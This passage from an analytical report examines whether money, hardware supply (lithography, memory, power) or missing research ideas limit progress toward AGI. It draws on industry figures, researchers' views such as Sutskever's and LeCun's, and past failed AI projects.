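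He can fairly reply that these systems are much more than large models. In 2024 he had already praised an entrant who kept training a small language model on each new puzzle, which he considered a way of assembling a program to solve it. Frieder's system uses several agents that write small programs, test them against the examples and revise them. The software around a model can also greatly affect its score. A third version of the test consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with a standard set-up, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own set-up, according to Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026). So new ideas did help, but researchers found many of them while working on LLMs.

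The claimed delay of five to ten years is much harder to defend. By March 2026 Chollet expected AGI around 2030, according to Summify's interview summary *François Chollet*. If both estimates were right, AGI would have arrived between 2020 and 2025 without OpenAI's influence. He may have changed his mind about one of them, but no other line of research was visibly close to AGI in those years.

### Would a neglected route have worked?

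A line of research that gets most of the money will probably produce most of the results, even if another would have done better with the same budget. So the fact that general systems came out of the heavily funded line of work does not prove either man wrong.

The failure of a poorly funded project is also weak evidence against its design. Suppose a design has a 10% chance of being sound, and that showing this would normally take $1 billion. With only $5 million, even a sound design would produce nothing impressive 95% of the time. If the project then produces nothing impressive, the chance that the design is sound falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. If a sound design would succeed 80% of the time with the full $1 billion, failure with that much funding would cut the chance to about 2%. By this reasoning, we can learn more about Vicarious's approach from its results with $250 million than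 about CogPrime from OpenCog's results with a small budget.

Neural networks are the best historical support for the complaint. They were out of favour for long periods before 2012, and a funder who judged them by their results in those years would have rejected the method that now dominates AI. But supporters of any idea that has never had much money, good or bad, can make the same defence, so it doesn't help a funder choose among them.

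A better test is whether an approach improves as its budget grows, even from a very small base. Language models were already improving this way before most of their funding arrived. GPT-3 and the research behind it probably cost less than twice what Goertzel wanted. Microsoft had already invested in OpenAI by then, but the tens of billions came later, after investors had seen what larger models could do.

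Some alternatives can now produce evidence of this kind cheaply. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a 2026 program that solves ARC puzzles by searching for short rules, without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three private scores of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, the program scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. That is far below the 2026 winners, and low cost at 13% doesn't guarantee that more computing would bring the program to 90%. Somebody could test this by running it with ten and then a hundred times as much computing.

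Chollet has since founded a lab to pursue a related approach, and Summify reports that he gives it a 10–15% chance of success. Odds like that can justify an investment if the payoff is large enough, and trying many such ideas would be cheap by 2026 standards. Giving $25 million to each of the 72 projects in the 2020 survey would cost $1.8 billion, less than a fifth of what Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter. Most would probably fail, and $25 million might be too little to build AGI by any route, but it could be enough to see which designs improve with more money.

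## The view that chips, electricity and building time run out before money

On this view, money stopped being the main limit once AI companies could raise tens of billions of dollars. The leading labs mostly want computing power, and in 2026 suppliers could not deliver it as fast as customers ordered it. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so a larger budget today mainly changes who gets the existing capacity. The claim is about the whole field over the next few years, so people who hold it can accept that an individual lab may be short of cash and that enough investment would eventually end the shortage.

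### From lithography machine to working data centre

The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon and are made only by ASML, in the Netherlands. Each can cost $300 million, according to RTÉ. In July ASML (2026) said it had capacity for about 65 of its standard EUV machines that year and planned 30% more for 2027, or about 85. By October customers had raised their forecasts again. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said planned supply would not fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028, and some customers were already asking about orders for 2030, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

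A full year's output of these ASML machines costs at most about $20 billion, close to what Anthropic spent on compute in the first nine months of 2026. The AI industry could therefore afford many more of them, but ASML can't expand quickly. In April it expected to ship 60 in 2026, and three months of strong demand raised that forecast by about five. When Epoch AI examined lead times in 2025, delivery took 12 to 18 months, and installing the equipment and getting it to work reliably brought the total to about two years.

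TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and AMD, buys these machines. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new generation of its technology takes five to seven years to develop and bring to full production. Adding a factory for an existing process is faster. In October TSMC announced another plant for its 3-nanometre chips and expected it to start production in the first half of 2028, according to Zhang in *TSMC's earnings call*.

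TSMC isn't short of money either. It held $110 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, well above its $60–64 billion investment budget for the year. Yet *TSMC sees no sign of slowing chip demand* (Park, 2026) reports that the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Historically, its total capacity has grown by less than 10% a year. The computing power it supplies can grow much faster, because newer chips do more with the same area of silicon and TSMC can give more of its capacity to AI.

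Finished processors then need packaging, which joins them to their memory on a single base. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method, was still in short supply in September. This shortage may ease sooner, because equipment for a packaging line arrives in about seven to nine months at best. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of a large expansion.

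The memory itself is harder to get. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to a processor very quickly. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, expects the shortage to last through 2030, and its chief executive has said that 2027 will be the worst year, according to *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (Roach, 2026). *RAMageddon is ready to rage on through 2030* (Schoon, 2026) reports that the company is already sold out through 2029. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) makes a narrower claim, based on the company's earnings presentation, that long-term agreements cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

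Meritz Securities, a Korean broker, estimated that Broadcom, Nvidia, Google and AMD wanted 95–100 billion gigabits of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2028. Market researchers had forecast total sales of only about 55 billion, according to *Is the HBM for 2028 already gone?* (Park, 2026). The real gap may be smaller, because buyers often ask for more than they need when they expect rationing, and the estimate could count some demand twice, since Broadcom helps to make Google's AI chips. But new investment would not produce much extra memory until the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

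SK Hynix could afford to invest more. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about $62 billion, twice the $30 billion minimum it planned to spend on new capacity that whole year. One reason for caution is that a factory opening in 2028 will need customers well into the 2030s. SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. So money does affect the shortage, through suppliers' doubts about future demand. If AI companies had made binding commitments to buy memory a few years earlier, there would probably be more of it now.

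### Power, and the tightest link

Chips need a building and electricity to run. Epoch AI estimated that a typical large data centre takes one to two years to build. The largest US power plants have historically taken two to six years. The wait for a grid connection varies by place. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that it could reach seven years for large data centres in Northern Virginia, which has the country's biggest cluster of them.

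Some developers avoid the grid by generating power on site, but gas turbine manufacturers are behind on production. In *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, Bryant (2026) writes that permits, local opposition and a lack of skilled workers cause further delays, and that top electricians now earn $750,000 a year. By early October, half of the large data centre projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. Companies that have never built a data centre are responsible for almost half of planned US capacity, so more delays seem likely.

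Analysts at Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, think power and sites are scarcer than chips. They wrote that "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them", and expected US developers to have about a third less electricity through 2028 than the chips sold in that period would need. The chipmaker TSMC doesn't expect this to reduce its sales. It sent a team to the United States to inspect power supplies and construction. Park reports that after allowing for both, and for its customers' finances, TSMC still found that demand exceeded what it could make.

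TSMC has an obvious interest in saying so, but both could be right. Customers may want more chips than TSMC can produce, while TSMC produces more than American sites can power. In that case electricity is the tightest constraint in the United States, and producing chips faster would not help much there. This is probably the best account of the situation in late 2026, though the evidence is thin. Even if it is correct, we shouldn't expect warehouses full of unused chips, because data centre owners try not to buy chips early. Amazon, for example, usually orders servers only a few months before a building opens.

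A data centre owner who is short of sites can also replace old chips with newer ones that do more with the same electricity. That increases demand for new chips and makes memory or TSMC's output the constraint again. The worst shortage can therefore change from year to year, and a company that spends heavily to fix one may soon run into another.

### Why larger clusters take longer

Epoch AI argues that compute growth will slow even if investors remain willing to spend, because each larger expansion takes longer. A small lab can rent chips within hours. A lab that wants a hundred times as many has to wait for somebody to build a data centre, and at a still larger scale it needs new chip factories.

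| What the lab needs | Approximate investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | less than $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

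On average, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

This delay depends on how investors behave. Suppose they pay for clusters costing $3 billion, $30 billion and $300 billion, which take two, three and five years to build. The largest is ready after ten years if they wait to see whether each cluster makes money before ordering the next, or after five if they order all three at once. Epoch AI expects investors to wait, because the returns are uncertain and a mistake at the largest scale would be extremely expensive.

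So far, the leading labs have waited less than this argument implies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic made its $895 billion in commitments to suppliers long before it could know how much the first of that capacity would earn. Builders can also beat the usual lead times. xAI completed the first phase of Colossus, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

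But rapid growth at a few labs doesn't show that the whole industry has avoided the problem. These labs can grow by taking over data centres that somebody else ordered years earlier. They can also keep increasing the size of their training runs for a year or two by moving chips from other work, even if their total compute grows more slowly. Longer lead times would therefore slow the total supply first and affect the best-funded labs later.

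### How much could one lab train by 2030?

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be physically possible by the end of the decade. It considered electricity, chip production, training data and latency, the delay when chips have to wait for each other's results. Adding more chips can't remove this delay, because many steps of a training run have to happen in order.

| Limit | Largest possible run by 2030 (FLOP) |
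|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The run would need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of power, as much as several large power stations produce. Power would run out first, followed by chips, but the estimates have such wide ranges that the order could easily be different.

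Power for AI has since grown quickly. All the AI data centres in North America had about 3 GW at the end of 2023. OpenAI alone had 1.9 GW two years later, and internally forecast more than 10 GW for 2027, according to Epoch AI. That would exceed the 8 GW that the 2024 study expected the best-supplied company to use for a single training run in 2030. However, OpenAI may miss its forecast, and it also needs power for experiments and for serving customers.

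Chip production looks more likely to limit training than it once did. The 2024 study named packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the bottlenecks, but expected planned factories to supply training with the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. If that stock kept tripling each year, it would pass 100 million by mid-2027, although training would get only part of it. Demand has grown even faster than supply, and SK Hynix's warning of a shortage through 2030 suggests that the tripling may not last.

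A lab might run out of money before it reached the physical limits in the table, even if it could not spend its money fast enough in 2026. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would cost about $450 billion at the rate used earlier for H800 chips, $2 an hour at a quarter of their peak speed. AI chips have become around 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued from the H800's release in 2023 to 2030, the run would cost about $70 billion. That is more than TSMC's entire investment budget for 2026, and it does not include the experiments leading up to the run.

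### Chinese labs with money but not enough chips

Chinese companies provide a partial test of what happens when a lab has money but can't freely buy chips, because the US government restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, paid for its early research with money from a hedge fund run by its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, Liang said the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money.

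Five months later, DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones. Its technical report put the cost of training at only $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. With 2,048 chips, that amount of training takes a little under two months.

This figure explicitly excludes earlier research and experiments, though many readers took it as the price of building the model. It also leaves out staff, and it uses a notional rent instead of what DeepSeek paid for its chips. If DeepSeek spent the same share of its research compute on final runs as MiniMax did, the total for research would be about $25 million. At OpenAI's 2024 share, it would be about $58 million. DeepSeek's engineers found efficient methods partly because their chips were limited, and Nvidia had given the H800 slower connections to comply with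 US rules.

V3 doesn't refute Liang's complaint. Epoch AI notes that a company could rent enough chips for a run of about that size from an ordinary cloud provider. A chip shortage would be a bigger problem for the experiments beforehand, for serving large numbers of users, and for any attempt to train a much larger successor. But Liang spoke when frontier labs spent far less than they do now. A hedge fund that could easily pay for V3 might not be able to match Anthropic's compute bill, even if the US lifted every restriction.

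Losing access to chips could slow Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models. Chinese labs were able to use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time in data centres abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it entirely loses access to chips abroad.

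If that forecast is right, chips are a binding constraint on Moonshot, since the same staff and money would produce new models half as often. The forecast could prove wrong, for example if the US grants some licences. The delay also wouldn't apply to the field as a whole, because other customers, possibly including American labs, will use the data centres that Moonshot can't.

An export ban is also an unusual kind of shortage, because a banned buyer can't legally get the chips at any price, whereas an American lab can get them by outbidding other buyers. The Chinese cases are therefore much better evidence about banned buyers than about labs that are free to bid.

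### Outbidding the other users of AI chips

The main reply to the shortage argument is based on the large share of AI compute that frontier labs don't use. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Anthropic probably more than 1 million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running worldwide, assuming new chips take three months to install. Google and Meta owned around a third of the world total, but perhaps half of theirs went to cloud customers, advert ranking and other uses outside their frontier labs.

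A richer lab can therefore keep growing even when the total supply is fixed. Anthropic reportedly spent about $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion in the third. The world's stock of AI compute would have grown about 70% over those six months if it kept to its recent pace of tripling each year. Higher prices account for some of the difference, so Anthropic's computing power grew less than its spending. But it got Colossus 1 because it could pay for it, and a lab with the same researchers and less money could not have done so.

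Money can therefore limit one company even when the supply of chips limits the field as a whole. An extra $10 billion would have let one smaller lab run more experiments in 2026, but giving every lab the same sum would mostly have raised the price of chips.

Labs have less room to outbid other buyers than their low share suggests. Cloud companies have already committed much of their capacity under long contracts. Other uses of AI can also be very profitable. Meta credits its recommendation systems with much of a 30% rise in the time people spend watching Instagram videos, which brings in advertising money, so a lab would have to offer a great deal for the chips running those systems. The labs' strongest competitors for compute are often other labs.

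How long the room lasts depends on the difference between two growth rates:

labs' share after t years = starting share × (labs' yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ

The first row below is the Epoch AI case already described. Other plausible inputs change the date by years.

| Labs counted | Starting share, end of 2025 | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
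| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 3× | 4.8 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 4× | 2.5× | 3.0 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 20% | 3× | 2.5× | 7.6 |
| Five largest frontier developers | 40% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 |

If all five of the largest developers expand at OpenAI's recent pace, they would use up most of the room for expansion by the middle of 2028. They could reach the practical limit earlier, because some of the remaining 20% to 50% will belong to users who won't sell. Slower growth in chip production also brings the date forward, so shortages of memory and power matter even to a lab that can outbid everyone today.

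If the leading labs' compute grew no faster than the world's total while chip rents kept rising, that would be the clearest sign that spending more was only raising prices and no longer getting them a larger share. A shortage of money could also slow the labs down, but if investors had stopped paying, the labs would bid less and rents should fall. If supply were the limit, labs signing new contracts would also have few chances to take over data centres that were already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, and would have to wait for new ones.

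Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter of 2026 are consistent with a market in which chips are scarce but a rich buyer can still get them. Regular figures for each lab's share of the world's working chips would be a better test, but most labs don't publish enough to calculate them. Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's capacity fairly well only because OpenAI had disclosed its data centres' power use.

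## The view that missing ideas are the limit

If nobody knows a method that leads to general intelligence, extra money mostly buys chips to run larger versions of methods that don't lead there. The products may improve and sell well while AGI stays about as far away as before. This claim is about the whole field over the next decade or so. A single lab can also lack ideas that its rivals already have, but it usually learns them through papers, rumours and people who leave those rivals.

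*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls the question of whether scaling is enough "arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting". Those who think it is not enough disagree about what is missing.

### Sutskever's return to research

In a 2017 email, Ilya Sutskever argued that researchers find the ideas once they have fast hardware. He now argues nearly the reverse. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, he said AI had gone through an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. He thought it was now returning to research, "just with big computers".

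Sutskever said companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment. Models improve dependably with more compute and data during pre-training, in which they learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, whereas research may yield nothing. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. Labs have since moved a lot of compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its scores. Patel said he knew of no scaling law for reinforcement learning as clean as the one for pre-training, and Sutskever didn't offer one.

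Sutskever also thinks good ideas rarely need the largest computers. AlexNet, the image-recognition network he helped build in 2012, used two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to about two chips from 2025. In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas but their computers weren't powerful enough to demonstrate them. By 2025, he said, there were "more companies than ideas by quite a bit".

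Patel replied that the transformer became the standard design only after researchers had tested it at larger and larger scales, and that a lab with 50 promising ideas needs compute to find out which is the next transformer. Sutskever answered that his own company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $3 billion and that richer rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and adding product features. His answer is only partly convincing, because Patel also cited estimates that OpenAI spent $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. The history is also skewed toward ideas that worked on a few chips, since we can't count the ones that would have worked only on thousands.

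Sutskever thinks the missing idea is an understanding of generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to something new. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Labs train models like the first student, so a model with high test scores may still show poor judgement on an ordinary software project.

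Evolution might explain part of the human advantage. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with most of what those skills require. But our distant ancestors didn't write software, and people still learn it from far fewer examples than models do. Sutskever infers that people have a better learning method, which researchers could in principle discover. He said he had ideas about it but couldn't discuss them. He also admitted that neurons might do more computing than we think, in which case more hardware would be part of the answer.

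He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years. He has changed his mind before, which is a reason not to rely much on his authority. He told Musk in 2016 that key ideas were missing, stressed hardware a year later, and in 2023 gave an interview in which Patel titled one chapter "New ideas are overrated". He may have been right each time, if the bottleneck changed.

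### LeCun on what language models lack

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks the leading labs are taking entirely the wrong approach. At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he said the industry had invested hundreds of billions of dollars on the assumption that language models would reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". He now has a company, AMI Labs, that depends on his being right, but he held the same view at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. In early 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he said that larger language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI.

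His best-known argument compares a language model with a four-year-old. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), on a Chinese technology site, sets out the arithmetic. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which is nearly all public text. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 terabytes

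child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

So the child has already taken in as much raw data as the model, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone can never produce human-level AI. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* adds that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all that text.

The comparison counts bytes, which are a poor measure of useful information because what a child sees changes very little from one moment to the next. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still develop general intelligence. The argument also applies only to text, and leading labs already train models on images and on problems whose answers a computer can check.

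LeCun's argument about prediction is harder to dismiss. In a talk in Seoul, reported in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences. Most events in the physical world are much less predictable. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. LeCun wants to build world models, which learn how the world behaves and predict the results of possible actions.

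Sutskever finds the driving example weak because a teenager already has excellent vision before the first lesson, and evolution may have supplied it. Since this report defines AGI by intellectual work, not physical labour, a system that can't drive could still qualify. LeCun's evidence counts against such a system only where intellectual work requires an intuitive understanding of physical objects, as it may in engineering or experimental science.

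He also says that language models can't really plan or search for an answer. They produce one token after another. Having them write out their reasoning first, called chain of thought, is "a very, very inefficient way" of approaching real reasoning, he told Gamble in *AI for the Real World*. But if chain of thought is only inefficient, a richer lab can pay for the extra compute. Sutskever similarly expects value functions, which estimate partway through a task whether it is going well, to make training more efficient, but he thinks a lab could get the same results without them, only more slowly. Money can substitute for ideas like these, so the view that missing ideas are the limit requires at least one missing idea that no affordable amount of compute can replace.

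### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed AI researchers for a report on the field's future. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey in AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% probably represents far fewer than 475 people. University researchers may also underestimate what large experiments can do because they seldom run them, though they have a smaller financial stake in the answer than the labs do.

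News outlets often misreported the result. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described it as a judgement on language models, though the question covered every current approach. Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, reported that researchers considered AGI unrealistic with existing technology and suggested that the money might be wasted. The survey shows widespread doubt that scale is enough, but almost nothing about how much else is needed, because someone who thinks AGI needs more scale and one modest new idea would give the same answer as someone who thinks it is a century away.

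The survey's other answers suggest what respondents thought was missing. About 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning that the program manipulates explicit facts and rules. The panel of experts behind the report also identified long-term planning, continual learning and memory of past events as missing, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. All of this was published in March 2025, before most of the results discussed below.

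### Is AGI a Manhattan Project away?

Even if ideas are missing now, a crash programme could work later. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas ask how anyone could recognise when that point had come. They write that if the United States had spent 40% of its national income on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew which problems to give the engineers. By 1942 physicists had divided the work into parts such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and money could speed up all of them at once.

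Levin and Maas say that a problem divided in this way has a larger "surface area". Suppose AGI needs four discoveries, each taking a good team two years. If the discoveries are independent, four teams can finish in two years instead of the eight that one team would need. If each discovery depends on the one before, the work takes eight years however many teams the funder hires.

They call the period when a crash programme could succeed a "runway", and suggest six signs that a field has reached it.

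| Sign of a runway | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Researchers have a list of sub-problems that together would yield AGI | Partly: they can list weaknesses, such as poor long-term memory, but don't agree on how to fix them |
| They can predict what extra resources will achieve | Partly: scaling laws predict a model's error, but not which jobs it can do |
| Progress depends more on capital than on rare insights | Mostly: compute is more than half of Anthropic's costs, though labs still need new methods |
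| There are several ways around each obstacle | Mixed: the largest labs use similar methods, while smaller companies try others |
| Experiments give results quickly | In programming and mathematics, yes; much less so for robots or projects lasting months |
| Well-informed companies and governments act as if a runway exists | Companies do: they invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year |

The last sign has changed most. In 2020 no AI lab had yearly funding in the billions of dollars, which Levin and Maas took as evidence that insiders saw no clear route. They estimated that a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon landings, each about 0.4% of US output at its peak, would cost $80 billion a year, which they thought only a few governments could afford. By 2026 OpenAI's compute budget alone was more than half that, and the largest cloud companies together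 were investing several times the full amount.

By Levin and Maas's reasoning, this spending is evidence that the field has reached the runway. That evidence is weaker than it would have been in 2020, because AI models now earn a lot of money, and a company can sensibly build a data centre for paying customers without knowing how to reach AGI. Levin and Maas also warn that a funder can be mistaken about where the field stands.

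They describe another possibility, in which AGI arrives without a gradual lead-up because it depends on one last discovery that costs almost nothing to apply and works on existing machines. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily bring that discovery forward, but the data centres would already be there when it came. This weakens the complaint that money buys more of the wrong thing, because a model trained by the wrong method may be a dead end, but its chips can usually run a better one.

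### Four expensive failures

Governments and companies have paid for ambitious routes to machine intelligence before, and people who think ideas are the limit often cite the results.

| Project | Approximate cost | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan, 1982–1992 | $400 million | Computers that reason by logic and converse in ordinary language | Working parallel computers and software that industry hardly used |
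| Strategic Computing Initiative, US, 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Machine intelligence for military uses, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for pilots | Better hardware and some useful prototypes, but no general intelligence |
| Cyc, US, from 1984 | $200 million over four decades | Common sense written out as logical statements, until the program could learn by reading | Tens of millions of statements and some commercial uses, but no general intelligence |
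| Human Brain Project, EU, 2013–2023 | €600 million | A computer simulation of the whole human brain | Brain maps and research tools, but no such simulation |

Japan's planners based their project on special computers for logic programming, but ordinary computers soon became fast enough to make them unattractive. More speed would probably not have saved the project, because the main thing missing was an idea. A program that reasons from facts and rules can discuss only subjects that people have given it information about, and nobody knew how to supply enough knowledge for an everyday conversation.

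The evidence from the Strategic Computing Initiative is more mixed. Levin and Maas say that DARPA, the US military research agency that ran it, wrongly believed it was already on the runway. But its researchers' computers also had only about a thousandth of the power that Moravec thought necessary to match the human retina. Self-driving cars later improved with neural networks. Researchers already knew the basic method for training these networks by the late 1980s, but they lacked the computing power and data to get much out of it.

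Cyc is the best evidence that missing ideas can limit progress. It ran for about 40 years, long enough for computers to become roughly a million times faster if their power doubled every two years. Its staff could keep adding statements, but the program never became able to learn most of what it needed by reading. Language models have since learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text, which took both a different idea and far more computing power than anyone had when Cyc began in 1984.

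The Human Brain Project is the weakest comparison, because its funders mostly wanted advances in medicine. It also lacked measurements, since nobody had mapped the connections in a human brain. Neuroscientists disagreed about which details a simulation should include, and in 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management.

Without adjusting for inflation, the four projects together cost a little over $2 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing in three weeks in the third quarter of 2026. Spending more doesn't protect today's labs from the same mistake, since a wrong method can fail at any price. The more important difference is that, unlike language models, none of the four projects had a record of steady improvement with scale when its funders committed to it.

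### What the systems of 2026 change

AI models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous problems in mathematics. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI (2026) published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. In December Anthropic's Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) describes in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

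LeCun told Gamble that the real mark of intelligence is solving new problems without having been trained on them. A model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, so in mathematics these systems appear to meet his standard. His answer, that mathematics consists of predictable sequences, is hard to reconcile with proofs that experts had failed to find for decades. A better defence is that a computer can check a proof, so a lab can train a model on vast numbers of attempts without paying anyone to mark them. Success in mathematics may therefore not carry over to running a company or designing a laboratory experiment.

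The results are weaker evidence against Sutskever's view. He expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thought they could bring in enormous revenue first. He didn't say how far they would go, so no particular success can prove him wrong. It is also unclear whether to credit the results to scaling or to new ideas. Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning was a new approach when labs began to use it heavily, but it builds on models that scaling produced. If every advance counts as a new idea once it has succeeded, the claim that scaling isn't enough can't be tested.

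The disagreement is easier to judge on three specific weaknesses.

**Continual learning.** People get better at a job by doing it, while a released model normally stays the same until its developer trains it again. Sutskever considers learning on the job so important that he no longer imagines superintelligence as a finished mind that can do every job. He described it to Patel as more like an extremely bright 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor at work. Developers partly get around the problem by letting a model keep notes and read them later. If notes are just an inefficient way to learn, more compute can make up for it, but if they can't capture months of experience, the field needs a new method.

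**Data efficiency.** Sutskever and LeCun contradict each other on how much data people learn from. Sutskever says that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction of the data used in pre-training, yet understands what they know more deeply than a model does. If he is right, more data of any kind is a poor substitute for a better way of learning. LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has already taken in as much data as the largest models. If he is right, people need plenty of data too, and a lab could spend money on collecting and processing more video. The lab would still need a way to learn from the video, and LeCun doesn't think that predicting every pixel is the answer, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

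**Reliability.** In late 2025 Sutskever complained that a model asked to fix a bug would introduce another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. Models have improved since, but they still make mistakes that matter. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. The manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000, which makes the success rate roughly 9%. That rate is remarkable for open problems, because mathematicians and proof-checking programs can discard the failures, but it would be useless for legal advice that takes a lawyer as long to check as to write.

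### Could AI find the missing ideas?

If AI systems can do original AI research, a lab can use compute to produce ideas, so a shortage of ideas is again partly a shortage of money. Some sceptics expect this to fail. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports their argument that current designs may be unable to invent the designs that would lead to AGI.

Researchers who build and test such systems were also cautious in mid-2026. Before the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of its co-authors predicted how well an AI agent would do. Seven gave it a 30% chance or less of reaching the highest standard, and seven named creativity and judgement as the most likely reason for failure. These were guesses by a small group, made before the mathematical results of that autumn.

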